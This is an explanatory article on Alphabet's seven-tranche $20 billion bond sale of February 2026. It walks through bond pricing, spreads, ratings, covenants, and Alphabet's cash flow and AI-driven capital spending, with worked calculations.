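# Alphabet's $20 billion dollar bond sale of February 2026 and its order book

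## What did Alphabet sell on 9 February 2026?

On 9 February 2026 Alphabet Inc., the parent company of Google, sold $20 billion of bonds in US dollars. The sale had seven tranches, or parts, each with its own size, maturity and interest rate. The shortest matures in 2029 and the longest in 2066. Press reports that morning had put the target at about $15 billion, and investors' orders passed $100 billion at their peak, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Set to Raise $20 Billion From US Dollar Bond Sale* (2026). The sale was due to close on 13 February, when buyers would pay for and receive their bonds.

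This was Alphabet's largest dollar bond sale. In November 2025 it had raised $17.5 billion in dollars and €6.5 billion in euros, according to *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) by its law firm, Cleary Gottlieb. On 10 February Alphabet also sold bonds worth £5.5 billion and 3.055 billion Swiss francs, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026). The sterling bonds included one that runs for 100 years. The three February sales together raised $31.51 billion, according to Reuters' *Alphabet bonds' lack of guardrails highlights investor confidence* (2026). They were legally separate, and none depended on the others to close. The $100 billion of orders was for the dollar bonds alone.

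### How a bond works

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. The borrower promises to pay interest on fixed dates and to return the face value on a final date, called the maturity date.

A hypothetical ten-year bond has a face value of $1,000 and pays $50 in interest a year. Its coupon, the fixed yearly interest as a percentage of face value, is 5%. An investor who buys the bond for $1,000 and holds it to maturity also earns a yield, or yearly return, of 5%. The two rates are equal only because the investor paid face value. The coupon stays fixed, but a later buyer's yield depends on the price they pay.

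Suppose that interest rates rise the day after the sale, so that new bonds of the same length and quality pay 6%. Nobody will now give $1,000 for $50 a year when the same money buys $60 a year elsewhere. The price of the older bond has to fall until the discount makes up for the low coupon. The fair price is the sum of all the promised payments, each reduced for the time the buyer has to wait. With the yield written as y:

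price = 50/(1 + y) + 50/(1 + y)² + … + 50/(1 + y)¹⁰ + 1,000/(1 + y)¹⁰

The sum is $1,000 at a yield of 5%, about $926 at 6%, and about $1,081 at 4%. A higher yield always means a lower price because the yield is in the denominator of every term.

The investor in this example has lost $74 on paper, even though nothing about the borrower has changed. The loss becomes real only if the investor sells in the secondary market, where investors trade already-issued bonds with each other. An investor who holds the bond for the full ten years still collects every coupon and the full $1,000.

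Such a change affects the price of a longer-term bond more. The same rise from 5% to 6% would reduce the price of a three-year version of the bond to about $973 and a forty-year version to about $850. Alphabet's dollar tranches cover almost exactly that range, so buyers of the 2066 bonds took on much more interest-rate risk than buyers of the 2029 bonds.

Bond traders measure yields in basis points. One basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a move from 5% to 6% is 100 basis points. On $20 billion of debt, one basis point comes to $2 million of interest a year.

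Traders also usually quote a company bond's spread, the extra yield over a US Treasury bond of similar maturity, rather than its yield alone. If a ten-year Treasury yields 4.4% and the invented bond yields 5%, the spread is 60 basis points. Investors want this extra yield because a company is more likely than the US government to miss a payment, and because corporate bonds are harder to sell quickly. If Treasury yields and the company's yield both rise by one percentage point, the price of the company's bond falls but its spread doesn't change. A wider spread means that investors want more yield to hold this company's debt, or corporate debt in general, so the spread is a better gauge of demand for Alphabet's bonds than the coupon is.

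Reports of the sale give spreads in either percentage points or basis points. Bloomberg reported the final spread on the 2066 tranche as 0.95 percentage point, and MNI's *PIPELINE* (2026), a bulletin for bond traders, lists the same spread as "+95".

### What the buyers can claim

*Alphabet's debt raise fuels forecasts for record year in corporate bond sales* (Reuters, 2026) describes the bonds as "senior unsecured notes". "Note" here means a bond. "Senior" means that in a bankruptcy the holders rank level with Alphabet's other ordinary lenders and ahead of any who agreed to be repaid later. "Unsecured" means that Alphabet pledged no particular asset, so bondholders have no claim on a data centre like the one a mortgage lender has on a house.

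The holders' claim is also on Alphabet Inc., not on Google. In its *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2026) for the sterling bonds, which have the same senior unsecured rank, Alphabet explained that subsidiaries such as Google conduct most of the group's business and do not guarantee the parent's bonds. If a subsidiary failed, its own creditors would have first claim on its assets, and the parent's bondholders would depend on what remained.

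At the end of 2025, few claims ranked ahead of the bondholders' claims. Google and certain other subsidiaries had about $2.5 billion of finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like debt) and no long-term borrowing, and Alphabet Inc. had no secured debt. But the group had also signed leases, mainly for data centres, that had not yet begun and carried $58.475 billion in future payments. Some of those will also become finance leases when they begin, so the claims ahead of the bondholders may grow.

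Lenders often guard against such changes with covenants, which are promises that restrict what a borrower may do. Alphabet warned buyers of the sterling bonds that they would get few covenants. The terms set no limit on further borrowing, require no minimum income or cash, and do not oblige Alphabet to buy the bonds back if someone takes over the company.

The missing takeover clause drew the most comment. Anthony Canales of Covenant Review, a research firm that studies bond terms, told Reuters that most investment-grade bonds have one and that Alphabet's do not. Oracle's $25 billion sale a week earlier and Meta's $30 billion sale in October 2025 also lacked one. Canales said this was because investors saw no great risk of needing the protection with companies this large. Julia Khandoshko, who runs the broker Mind Money, worried that buyers in the secondary market would have fewer rules to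 rely on.

Canales is probably right about takeovers, since very few buyers could afford Alphabet. The freedom to add debt matters more in practice. Alphabet returned to the bond market after about three months, and five days before the sale it had announced capital expenditure of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026. Investors who bought in February had no contractual say in how much more it borrowed.

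### Alphabet's credit ratings

Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to pay their debts in full and on time. When Alphabet sold the bonds, Moody's rated the company Aa2 and S&P rated it AA+. Both agencies had a stable outlook, meaning they did not expect to change their ratings soon.

Aa2 is the third-highest of the 21 steps, or notches, on Moody's scale, according to Atlas Magazine's *Moody's ratings*. The number shows the position within a letter grade, with 1 for the higher end and 2 for the middle. S&P uses plus and minus signs for the same purpose, but only from AA downwards, according to Atlas Magazine's *S&P rating scale*, so AA+ comes directly below the top rating of AAA. S&P therefore rated Alphabet one notch higher than Moody's did.

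| Moody's | S&P | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Aaa | AAA | Investment grade |
| Aa1 | **AA+ (Alphabet)** | Investment grade |
| **Aa2 (Alphabet)** | AA | Investment grade |
| Aa3 | AA- | Investment grade |
| A1 to A3 | A+ to A- | Investment grade |
| Baa1 to Baa3 | BBB+ to BBB- | Investment grade |
| Ba1 and lower | BB+ and lower | Speculative grade, or "junk" |

Investment grade is the upper range of the rating scale, down to Baa3 at Moody's and BBB- at S&P. Many insurers and pension funds have rules that keep them wholly or mostly in investment-grade debt, so a company with such a rating can sell to far more buyers. Alphabet would have to drop eight notches at Moody's and nine at S&P to fall into speculative grade.

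S&P Global Ratings (2025) defines AA debt as differing from the highest-rated debt "only to a small degree", with the borrower's capacity to pay being "very strong". BBB debt has adequate protection, but a bad economy is more likely to weaken the borrower's capacity to pay.

Alphabet reminded investors that ratings assess its ability to pay debts when due, that they are not recommendations to buy, and that an agency can change or withdraw them at any time. Ratings also do not measure whether a bond is cheap or expensive. The hypothetical bond above lost 7% of its price although nothing about the borrower changed, and the same could happen to a bond rated AAA.

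### Who took part

Alphabet was the issuer, or borrower. It sold the bonds through a group of banks called underwriters. Underwriters buy bonds from the issuer at a small discount, which is their fee, and resell them to investors.

BofA Securities, Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan led the sale as joint global coordinators, a role they also had in the sterling sale. Cleary Gottlieb listed these three banks, along with Deutsche Bank, RBC Capital Markets and Wells Fargo, as representatives of the underwriters. A sale's bookrunners are the banks that market it, collect the orders and decide how many bonds each investor gets. The name comes from the order book, their record of how much each investor asks for and at what spread.

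Bookrunners sometimes support a bond's price after the sale. Alphabet disclosed that Goldman Sachs might trade in the sterling bonds for a limited time to keep their price higher than it would otherwise be. Such support is legal and common, and it is one reason to treat a new bond's price with some caution in its first days.

Most buyers in a sale of this kind are institutions, such as asset managers, insurers and pension funds, that place orders in the millions. Small savers usually invest through a fund or a pension. In the sterling sale, Alphabet set a minimum purchase of £100,000 and barred the banks from offering the bonds to retail investors in Britain and the European Economic Area.

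The last party is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator with which Alphabet registered the dollar bonds. Large companies can file a general prospectus in advance, then add a supplement with the specific terms of each sale. This is called shelf registration. Alphabet's general prospectus was dated 25 April 2025. Because most of the paperwork is already done, a company can announce a sale in the morning and set the terms the same day.

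Registration is a disclosure requirement. The SEC does not approve the bonds or vouch for the prospectus's accuracy, and telling an investor that it has done either is a crime. Investors have reason to rely on the filings because US securities law makes a company liable for material errors in them.

### Filed terms and press reports

Alphabet had to file the size, coupon and maturity of each tranche, so they are on record. Cleary Gottlieb published the same terms on the day of the sale, with coupons from 3.7% on the 2029 bonds to 5.75% on the 2066 bonds. MNI listed the same seven sizes when the sale launched, and they add up to exactly $20 billion.

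Alphabet said it would use the proceeds for "general corporate purposes", possibly including repaying older debt. It did not commit the money to data centres or AI. The connection with AI comes from the company's spending plan and from how journalists and investors interpreted the sale. That connection is reasonable, but bondholders have no right to insist that Alphabet spend the money on AI.

The $15 billion target comes from unnamed people with direct knowledge of the sale, cited in Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Looks to Raise About $15 Billion From US Bond Sale* (2026). That story appeared at 15:30 UTC (10:30 a.m. in New York), before Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Embarks on Global Bond Spree to Fund Record Spending* (2026) and other reports gave the final total, so nobody can have lowered the target afterwards to make the increase look bigger. The sources may still have chosen a cautious number,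 since a sale that grows during the day makes a better impression than one that shrinks.

The reported size of the order book also comes from unnamed people, and it is harder to check because bookrunners keep the book private and Alphabet had no duty to publish it. Reuters also reported orders of over $100 billion on 13 February, but this adds only a little support because its reporters may well have spoken to the same circle of bankers and investors. People who run a sale see the orders first-hand, but they benefit from a reputation for strong demand. The $100 billion figure is for the peak book, the highest total during the day, which can be well above the final book of orders that remain once the bookrunners have set the price.

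## Why did a company with so much cash borrow?

Alphabet ended 2025 with $126.8 billion in cash and securities it could sell quickly, more than six times what it raised in the dollar sale. Its annual revenue passed $400 billion for the first time, reaching $402.8 billion, according to the results it announced on 4 February (*Form 8-K*, 2026). It planned to roughly double its capital expenditure and had two acquisitions to pay for. It could have paid for a great deal without borrowing, but it seems to have preferred to keep its savings.

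Only $30.7 billion of those savings was cash or something close to it, such as money market funds. The other $96.1 billion was in securities, according to Alphabet's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025. These included $50.5 billion of government bonds and $21.6 billion of other companies' debt, so Alphabet was a large lender as well as a borrower.

Alphabet's business brought in $164.7 billion of operating cash in 2025, the money left after running costs and taxes. The company spent $91.4 billion of that on capital expenditure, leaving free cash flow of $73.3 billion. Free cash flow had been almost the same in 2024, at $72.8 billion. Operating cash grew by $39.4 billion between the two years, but capital expenditure grew by $38.9 billion.

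Alphabet spent most of the $73.3 billion: $45.7 billion on share buybacks, $10.0 billion on dividends and $14.2 billion on payments connected with employees' share awards, mainly taxes. That left about $3 billion. Yet its cash and securities grew by $31.2 billion during the year, because it borrowed $32.1 billion more than it repaid. In effect, about a quarter of the cash and securities it held in February 2026 was recently borrowed money.

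### What doubling the spending does to free cash flow

Alphabet's guidance for capital spending in 2026 had a midpoint of $180 billion, 1.97 times what it spent in 2025. Anat Ashkenazi, its chief financial officer, told analysts that most of the money would go to computing capacity for AI, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript*. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, needed this capacity to develop models, and just over half of the machine-learning capacity would go to the cloud business, which rents computing to other companies.

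Customers had signed contracts for $242.8 billion of services that Alphabet had yet to deliver, mainly in its cloud business. Alphabet expected to record just over half of that as revenue within two years. It had to build the data centres first, so much of the cost would come before the revenue.

Free cash flow is operating cash minus capital expenditure. If operating cash had stayed at its 2025 level, spending $180 billion would have turned a surplus of $73.3 billion into a deficit:

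164.7 − 180 = −15.3

The table repeats the sum for different rates of growth in operating cash and for both ends of the guidance, in billions of dollars.

| Growth in operating cash | Operating cash | Free cash flow if Alphabet spends 175 | If it spends 180 | If it spends 185 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 164.7 | −10.3 | −15.3 | −20.3 |
| 10% | 181.2 | 6.2 | 1.2 | −3.8 |
| 15% (revenue growth in 2025) | 189.4 | 14.4 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
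| 31% (operating cash growth in 2025) | 216.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 31.5 |

At the midpoint of Alphabet's capital spending forecast for 2026, operating cash flow had to grow by 9.3% for free cash flow to break even. It had grown by 31% the year before, so in February a free cash flow deficit for 2026 was possible but not the obvious forecast. Keeping free cash flow at $73.3 billion was much less realistic, because operating cash flow would have had to grow by 54%.

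Free cash flow also has to cover everything outside the capital budget. Alphabet had agreed to buy Wiz, a cloud security company, for $32.0 billion and Intersect, an energy and data centre developer, for $4.8 billion plus its debts. If dividends and share-award payments stayed at their 2025 level, these four items would come to about $61 billion. Before any share buybacks, Alphabet would have been more than $50 billion short if operating cash grew by 15%, and about $25 billion short even if it grew as fast as in 2025. Alphabet could have covered either gap from its savings, but not every year.

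Alphabet's spending guidance was uncertain. Ashkenazi said at a Morgan Stanley conference on 3 March that the company had first expected to spend about $75 billion in 2025 but spent $91 billion (Alphabet, 2026). Demand had exceeded its expectations, and faster construction or earlier chip deliveries can also make spending happen sooner. In April, Alphabet raised its 2026 range to $180–190 billion (S&P Global, 2026).

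### Did the bonds "fund AI"?

Alphabet said its February bond sales in all three currencies were for "general corporate purposes", but journalists typically explained them as a way to fund AI, as in Bloomberg Law's headline *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026).

Repaying older debt cannot have been the main aim of the sale, though it was one possible use. Only $2.0 billion of Alphabet's notes were due within a year, equal to a tenth of the dollar sale, and they were still outstanding on 31 March. The first-quarter cash flows in Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) give a better idea of where the money went.

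| Money in, January to March 2026 | $ billion | Money out | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash | 45.8 | Capital expenditure | 35.7 |
| New debt, after costs | 31.4 | Acquisitions and intangible assets | 33.6 |
| Sale of stakes in subsidiaries | 3.2 | Share-award payments | 5.5 |
| | | Dividends | 2.5 |
| | | Debt repayments | 1.5 |
| | | Share buybacks | 0 |
| | | Other | 1.2 |
| **Total** | **80.4** | **Total** | **80.0** |

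Alphabet's operating cash flow covered all its capital expenditure in the quarter, with $10.1 billion left over. The new debt is much closer in size to the cost of its acquisitions. Alphabet completed its purchase of Intersect on 10 March for $5.9 billion and of Wiz the next day for $29.5 billion, both after price adjustments. These figures fit the 'bonds paid for Wiz' explanation at least as well as the view that they fund AI.

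Neither statement can be proved, because borrowed and earned dollars are interchangeable once they are in the same account. But without the $31.4 billion, Alphabet would have had to sell about a quarter of its savings, postpone an acquisition or build less. It had already stopped buying back shares, on which it had spent $15.1 billion in the first quarter of 2025, although its directors had authorised another $69.5 billion of purchases.

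The first quarter also makes the building programme look more affordable than it was. Ashkenazi had said that spending would rise during the year. To reach $180 billion, Alphabet would have to spend an average of $48 billion in each remaining quarter, more than its operations generated in the first. At the end of March it also owed $24.1 billion for property and equipment it had already recorded, up from $15.1 billion at the end of December.

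The press description fairly explains why Alphabet needed more money, since AI infrastructure was the largest and fastest-growing item in its budget. But the evidence does not establish that the bondholders' money was spent on it.

### Why bonds rather than savings or new shares?

Alphabet's stated purpose does not explain why it chose bonds, so any explanation has to rely on its accounts and on Ashkenazi's general remarks about spending. She told analysts in February that Alphabet wanted to invest in a way that "maintains a very healthy financial position for the organization".

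Borrowing let Alphabet keep its savings at little cost. It earned $1.38 billion of interest in the first quarter, equivalent to about 4.4% a year on its cash and securities. The average coupon on the new dollar bonds, weighted by size, was 4.80%. Borrowing $20 billion while keeping $20 billion of securities therefore cost about 0.4 percentage points, or roughly $90 million a year before tax. That is a small amount to pay for keeping that money in reserve, given Alphabet's $164.7 billion of operating cash flow.

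Borrowing let Alphabet keep its cash in reserve in case it faced large bills or a downturn. At the end of 2025 it had set aside $15.6 billion for legal and regulatory fines and settlements, mostly European Commission fines, that it might have to pay within a year. It also had $113.0 billion of purchase commitments due within a year, mainly for equipment. Much of that overlapped with the capital budget, but the commitments limited how quickly Alphabet could cut back if business turned bad. With its cash in reserve, it could keep building even if investors became unwilling to lend.

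Alphabet also had seemingly cheaper ways to borrow for short periods. It could sell up to $25 billion of commercial paper, which is debt that companies usually repay within a few months, and it had $10 billion of unused bank credit. But a company that relies on short-term debt has to keep renewing it at whatever interest rate lenders then want. Selling long bonds fixed the rate for years and left both sources free for an emergency.

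Tax is one reason to prefer issuing bonds to issuing shares. A US company can generally deduct interest from its taxable profit, but not dividends. Alphabet pays about $960 million a year in interest on the dollar bonds. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the deduction saves it about $200 million a year, which reduces the effective interest rate from about 4.8% to 3.8%. The deduction is a much weaker reason to borrow instead of spending savings, because Alphabet also pays tax on the interest its savings earn.

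Bonds cost Alphabet slightly more at first than new shares would have, but they become cheaper if its profits grow enough. In March, Brian Nowak, the Morgan Stanley analyst who interviewed Ashkenazi, put Alphabet's market value at almost $4 trillion. At that value, $20 billion of new shares would have been about 0.5% of the company, with a claim on about $660 million of its 2025 profit, slightly less than the bonds' interest after tax. But the shareholders' claim would grow with profits and have no end date, while the interest stays the same. If profits grew by 15% a year, the claim would double to about $1.3 billion in five years.

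Bonds are the better bargain for existing shareholders if they expect that kind of growth. But a company must pay interest even in bad years, whereas it can cut its dividend. In June 2026, Alphabet turned to selling shares to raise about $85 billion, according to Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026).

### Forty-year bonds and six-year servers

Borrowers often try to match the length of a loan to the life of what they buy, as when a household pays for a house over 30 years and a car over five. Long bonds suit data centre buildings, which Ashkenazi said could last 40 years or longer. But she said about 60% of the investment goes into servers, and 40% into data centres and networking equipment. In its accounts, Alphabet spreads the cost of servers and networking equipment over about six years.

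A common objection to very long technology bonds is that the debt outlasts the equipment it pays for. A server that Alphabet buys in 2026 will probably be scrap by the mid-2030s. The company may replace it six times before the 2066 bonds mature, and until then it will still be paying 5.75% a year on the money it borrowed to buy the first one.

The objection is not decisive, because the bonds are unsecured and not tied to particular servers. Alphabet repays them from the whole company's cash flow, including the money from search advertising and YouTube. The $20 billion equals about 44 days of operating cash flow at the 2025 rate. The 2066 bonds have the longest maturity in the dollar sale, where the average, weighted by size, is 15 years.

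This reply resolves the mismatch in dates, but Alphabet must still pay to replace the servers. If 60% of $180 billion goes into servers, that $108 billion would add $18 billion a year in depreciation, the yearly charge for wear and ageing, over six years. Alphabet's depreciation on all its property and equipment was $21.1 billion in 2025, so a single year's server purchases could nearly double it. To stay in the same business, Alphabet will have to keep buying new servers, and only the money left after that can go to lenders or shareholders.

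A buyer of the 2066 bonds is therefore betting that Alphabet will still be profitable after several generations of equipment. Alphabet's advertising income makes that a reasonable bet, but it would be much riskier with a company that only rented out servers.

### The sterling and Swiss franc bonds

The sterling and Swiss franc sales of 10 February together raised about $11.5 billion. Each was the largest corporate bond sale ever in its market, according to Bloomberg Law. Alphabet probably used three currencies because they have different buyers. Another $11.5 billion of dollar bonds would have competed with the $20 billion just sold, and investors might have wanted a wider spread on all of them. British pension funds and life insurers need sterling income to pay sterling pensions, some of them decades away. The sterling bonds had an average maturity of 31 years, compared with 10 for the Swiss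 franc bonds.

The longest sterling tranche was £1 billion at 6.125%, due in 2126. It yielded 1.2 percentage points more than UK government bonds, according to a person familiar with the sale cited in Semafor's *Google goes long with 100-year bond* (2026). The last technology company to sell a 100-year bond was Motorola in 1997. The final repayment adds little to the price because, at a yield of 6.125%, £1 billion due in 100 years is worth only about £2.6 million today. Interest is £61.25 million a year, and the first 50 years of it account for about 95% of the bond's value.

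Coupons on the Swiss franc bonds averaged only 1.06% because Swiss interest rates are low, but the debt becomes more expensive to repay if the franc rises against the dollar. Alphabet earns about half its revenue outside the United States and uses some of its foreign-currency debt as a hedge against currency losses. If the pound falls, for example, a British subsidiary is worth fewer dollars, but the sterling debt also takes fewer dollars to repay. On 31 March Alphabet was using $19.6 billion of foreign-currency debt in this way.

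### The effect on Alphabet's balance sheet

Alphabet's long-term debt grew about sevenfold in 15 months. The November 2025 bond sale contributed to that increase, and the February sales account for nearly all of the growth after December.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and securities | 95.7 | 126.8 | 126.8 |
| Long-term debt | 10.9 | 46.5 | 77.5 |
| Cash and securities minus long-term debt | 84.8 | 80.3 | 49.3 |

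Alphabet's savings at the end of March were within $3 million of their level at the end of December, even after it had paid for Wiz and Intersect. But its savings minus its long-term debt had fallen by $31 billion. Alphabet could still have repaid every bond from its savings.

Alphabet's interest expense for the quarter was $533 million, up from $34 million a year earlier. It also incurred $265 million in interest that accounting rules required it to include in the cost of assets under construction. Together these came to about $800 million, or 2% of the quarter's operating income of $39.7 billion. Alphabet still earned more interest than it owed. The quarter included only about half the usual quarterly interest on the dollar and sterling bonds, and even less on the Swiss ones. Over a full year, the three February sales add about $1.4 billion in interest.

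Long-term debt also leaves out much of what Alphabet had promised to pay. Future payments on leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres, rose from $58.5 billion to $75.6 billion in the quarter. Alphabet had also agreed to cover up to $28.4 billion of other parties' data centre obligations if they defaulted, up from $16.9 billion in December. Purchase commitments and similar contracts more than doubled, from $149.1 billion to $332.4 billion. Alphabet will receive equipment, energy and services in return for much of this money, so adding it to the bonds would exaggerate the debt. But Alphabet will make these payments from the same cash flow it uses to pay interest to bondholders.

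## How were the seven tranches sized and priced?

Alphabet pays about $961 million a year in interest on the dollar bonds, with higher rates on the longer bonds. In the table below, the sizes and coupons come from Cleary Gottlieb and the spreads from MNI. The last column is size multiplied by coupon.

| Matures | Years | Size ($ billion) | Coupon | Spread (basis points) | Yearly interest ($ million) |
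|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3 | 2.50 | 3.700% | 27 | 92.5 |
| 2031 | 5 | 3.00 | 4.100% | 43 | 123.0 |
| 2033 | 7 | 3.00 | 4.400% | 53 | 132.0 |
| 2036 | 10 | 4.25 | 4.800% | 63 | 204.0 |
| 2046 | 20 | 1.50 | 5.500% | 75 | 82.5 |
| 2056 | 30 | 4.00 | 5.650% | 83 | 226.0 |
| 2066 | 40 | 1.75 | 5.750% | 95 | 100.6 |
| **Total or average** | **15.3** | **20.00** | **4.80%** | **62** | **960.6** |

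The averages in the bottom row give each tranche a weight equal to its share of the $20 billion. For the coupon, the sum is:

(2.5 × 3.700 + 3 × 4.100 + 3 × 4.400 + 4.25 × 4.800 + 1.5 × 5.500 + 4 × 5.650 + 1.75 × 5.750) / 20 = 4.803

The average coupon and maturity both match Alphabet's first-quarter accounts. The average spread is 61.7 basis points. Each basis point on $20 billion is $2 million a year, so Alphabet pays about $123 million a year more than the US government would have paid to borrow the same sums for the same periods. That is roughly an eighth of the interest bill, and Treasury yields account for the rest.

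The annual interest bill will shrink as the bonds mature. It drops to $868 million after the first repayment in 2029, to $409 million after the 2036 bonds are repaid, and to $101 million for the last ten years. If Alphabet lets every tranche run to maturity, it will pay $16.3 billion of interest in total. The 2056 bonds account for $6.8 billion of that because the tranche is large and has a long term.

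With seven maturity dates, Alphabet never has to repay more than $4.25 billion of these bonds in one year. If it had borrowed the full $20 billion for three years at 3.7%, it would have paid $740 million a year in interest, $221 million less than on the seven tranches, but the whole amount would have fallen due in February 2029. Alphabet would also have needed enough buyers for $20 billion of three-year debt, and they would probably have wanted a spread of more than 27 basis points.

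### From a spread to a price

The spreads in the table are from the launch, when the bookrunners announce the final size and spread of each tranche. By then the spread on the 2066 bonds had fallen from where it started that morning. Because Treasury yields move all day, the banks don't set the yield on each tranche until pricing, usually a few hours later, when they add the spread to the current yield on a chosen Treasury bond.

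The 2029 bonds ended up with a yield of 3.829%, and the 2066 bonds with one of 5.794%. Subtracting the spreads gives the Treasury yields behind them:

3.829 − 0.27 = 3.559

5.794 − 0.95 = 4.844

The US government does not sell 40-year bonds, so banks normally price a 40-year company bond against the 30-year Treasury. If they did that here, the 2056 and 2066 bonds shared a benchmark, and the 2056 bonds yielded about 5.674% (4.844% + 0.83%). This yield is inferred, but it fits well with the 2056 bonds' 5.65% coupon.

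Alphabet's 2066 bonds yielded 1.965 percentage points more than its 2029 bonds. Higher Treasury yields accounted for 1.285 points of that difference, and a wider spread over Treasuries accounted for the other 0.68. About two-thirds of the extra cost of borrowing for longer would therefore have applied to any borrower, including the US government.

The banks set the coupon last, at a round number just below the yield. The buyer pays slightly less than face value, which raises the return from the 5.75% coupon to 5.794%.

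### The 2066 bond in full

The ten-year example earlier paid interest once a year, but Alphabet's dollar bonds pay twice a year. For each $100 of face value, a holder of the 2066 bonds receives $2.875 every six months, 80 times, and then the $100. With c for the yearly coupon, y for the yearly yield and n for the number of half-years, the price is:

price = (c/2) × [1 − (1 + y/2)⁻ⁿ] / (y/2) + 100 × (1 + y/2)⁻ⁿ

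Dividing the part in square brackets by y/2 gives the same answer as discounting each of the 80 coupons separately and adding up the results.

For this bond c/2 is 2.875, y/2 is 0.02897 and n is 80. The discount factor for the final payment is 1.02897⁻⁸⁰, or 0.1018, so a dollar due in 2066 was worth about ten cents at the sale. The rest follows:

coupons: 2.875 × (1 − 0.1018) / 0.02897 = 89.14

final repayment: 100 × 0.1018 = 10.18

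price: 89.14 + 10.18 = 99.32

An investor therefore paid about $993 for every $1,000 of face value. The discount on the whole $1.75 billion tranche was about $12 million. The same formula gives a price of 99.64% of face value for the 2029 bonds.

Coupons make up nine-tenths of the 2066 bond's value, and payments in roughly the first 12 years make up half. The bond's value depends much more on Alphabet's interest payments in the 2030s than on the repayment in 2066.

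The twice-yearly payments also affect comparisons with Alphabet's bonds in other currencies. Bond traders double the half-yearly rate to get 5.794%, which ignores what a holder can earn by reinvesting the first payment for the second half of the year. Including those earnings raises the yearly return to 5.88%. Alphabet's sterling and Swiss franc bonds pay interest once a year, so it is fairer to compare their yields with 5.88%.

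### Why longer bonds pay a wider spread

The obvious explanation is that a company has more time to fail in 40 years than in three. That is true, but it does not explain the pattern. A spread is a yearly payment, so the holder of a longer bond already collects it for more years. If the risk of default were the same every year, and investors wanted payment for nothing else, the spread would be the same at every maturity. It would be roughly:

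spread = yearly chance of default × share of the money lost in a default

Default risk alone would make the spread rise with maturity only if the yearly risk of default grew over time. That is reasonable to expect for Alphabet, because a company rated AA+ can be upgraded by only one notch but downgraded by many, and nobody knows what the search business will look like in 2050.

Still, default risk can explain only part of the 95 basis points. If lenders lose 60% of their money in a default, a common assumption for unsecured bonds, a spread of 0.95% would compensate them for a default risk of about 1.6% a year, or a 47% chance of default before 2066. Few buyers of an AA+ bond can have believed default was that likely. The same calculation for the 2029 bonds gives a chance of about 1.3% over three years, which is also high for such a rating, though not absurdly so.

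Much of the remaining spread probably compensates investors for the risk of having to sell at a bad time. If the spread on the 2066 bonds widened by 10 basis points, their price would fall by about 1.5 points, from 99.3 to 97.8. The same widening would lower the price of the 2029 bonds by less than 0.3 points. The 2066 bonds pay three and a half times the spread of the 2029 bonds, but their price moves more than five times as much. Their 95 basis points therefore looks rather thin as protection, since a widening of about 6 basis points would wipe out a year of that spread, against nearly 10 for the 2029 bonds.

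The spread also rose unevenly with maturity. It grew by 8 basis points per extra year between three and five years, by less than one between 20 and 30 years, and slightly faster than that between 30 and 40 years. If the 30-year Treasury was the benchmark for the two longest tranches, the spread on the 2066 bonds also had to cover ten years for which no Treasury yield exists.

Thermo Fisher, a laboratory equipment maker with lower credit ratings than Alphabet, sold $3.8 billion of bonds on the same day. Comparing the two sales helps to separate Alphabet's own risk from the general cost of long-term borrowing. MNI listed four maturities that both companies used.

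| Years | Alphabet's spread | Thermo Fisher's spread | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43 | 47 | 4 |
| 7 | 53 | 62 | 9 |
| 10 | 63 | 70 | 7 |
| 20 | 75 | 75 | 0 |

Alphabet's better ratings saved it 4 to 9 basis points compared with Thermo Fisher on maturities up to ten years, and nothing at 20 years. Investors may have wanted more yield on Alphabet's 20-year bonds because they expected it to keep selling long-term debt. Thermo Fisher also needed buyers for only $750 million of 20-year bonds, half of Alphabet's $1.5 billion. Comparing two sales cannot show which factor mattered more, but it suggests that investors in long-term bonds did not treat Alphabet as a much safer borrower than an ordinary large company.

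### Who usually buys which maturity

The bookrunners keep the list of buyers private, so the following describes how this market usually divides, not who bought Alphabet's bonds.

Banks and short-term bond funds tend to buy short-dated bonds. Their depositors and investors can withdraw money at short notice, so they want bonds that will not lose much value in the meantime. Companies with spare cash buy short-dated bonds for the same reason. General bond funds buy across maturities and are important buyers of five- to ten-year bonds.

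Life insurers and pension funds dominate the market for the longest bonds because they have promised to make payments decades from now. A pension fund that owes $1 million in 30 years needs about $192,000 today at an interest rate of 5.65%. If the rate falls to 4.65%, it needs about $256,000, or a third more, for the same pension. A one-point fall in yields would raise the price of Alphabet's 2056 bonds by about 16% and that of the 2029 bonds by about 3%. If the fund had invested its $192,000 in the 2056 bonds, the gain would cover around half of the extra money it needs, while the gain on the 2029 bonds would cover hardly any.

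Such a fund cares less about the price swings that make a 40-year bond risky for a bank, because the value of its debts moves in the same direction. This protects it against general changes in interest rates, but not against a loss of confidence in Alphabet that widens only the spread.

A borrower that offers both short and long bonds can draw on groups of investors that hardly compete with each other, which is probably the main reason the $20 billion sale has seven parts. Some small investors can take part too, since the 2031 bonds have a minimum denomination of only $2,000, according to TradingView's data page *Alphabet Inc. 4.1% 15-FEB-2031*. The minimum for the sterling bonds is £100,000.

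### The large 10-year and 30-year parts

Alphabet raised $8.25 billion, or 41% of the total, from the 2036 and 2056 bonds. The 2046 bonds, which mature between those two, raised $1.5 billion, the smallest amount of the seven tranches. Alphabet did not explain the sizes, so the reasons have to be inferred from the prices and from how the market works.

Ten and 30 years are standard maturities for both governments and companies. Investors trade the matching Treasury bonds heavily, so a new company bond is easy to compare with them and to hedge. The 20-year maturity is less popular with investors, many of whom formed their habits between 1986 and 2020, when the US Treasury sold no 20-year bonds.

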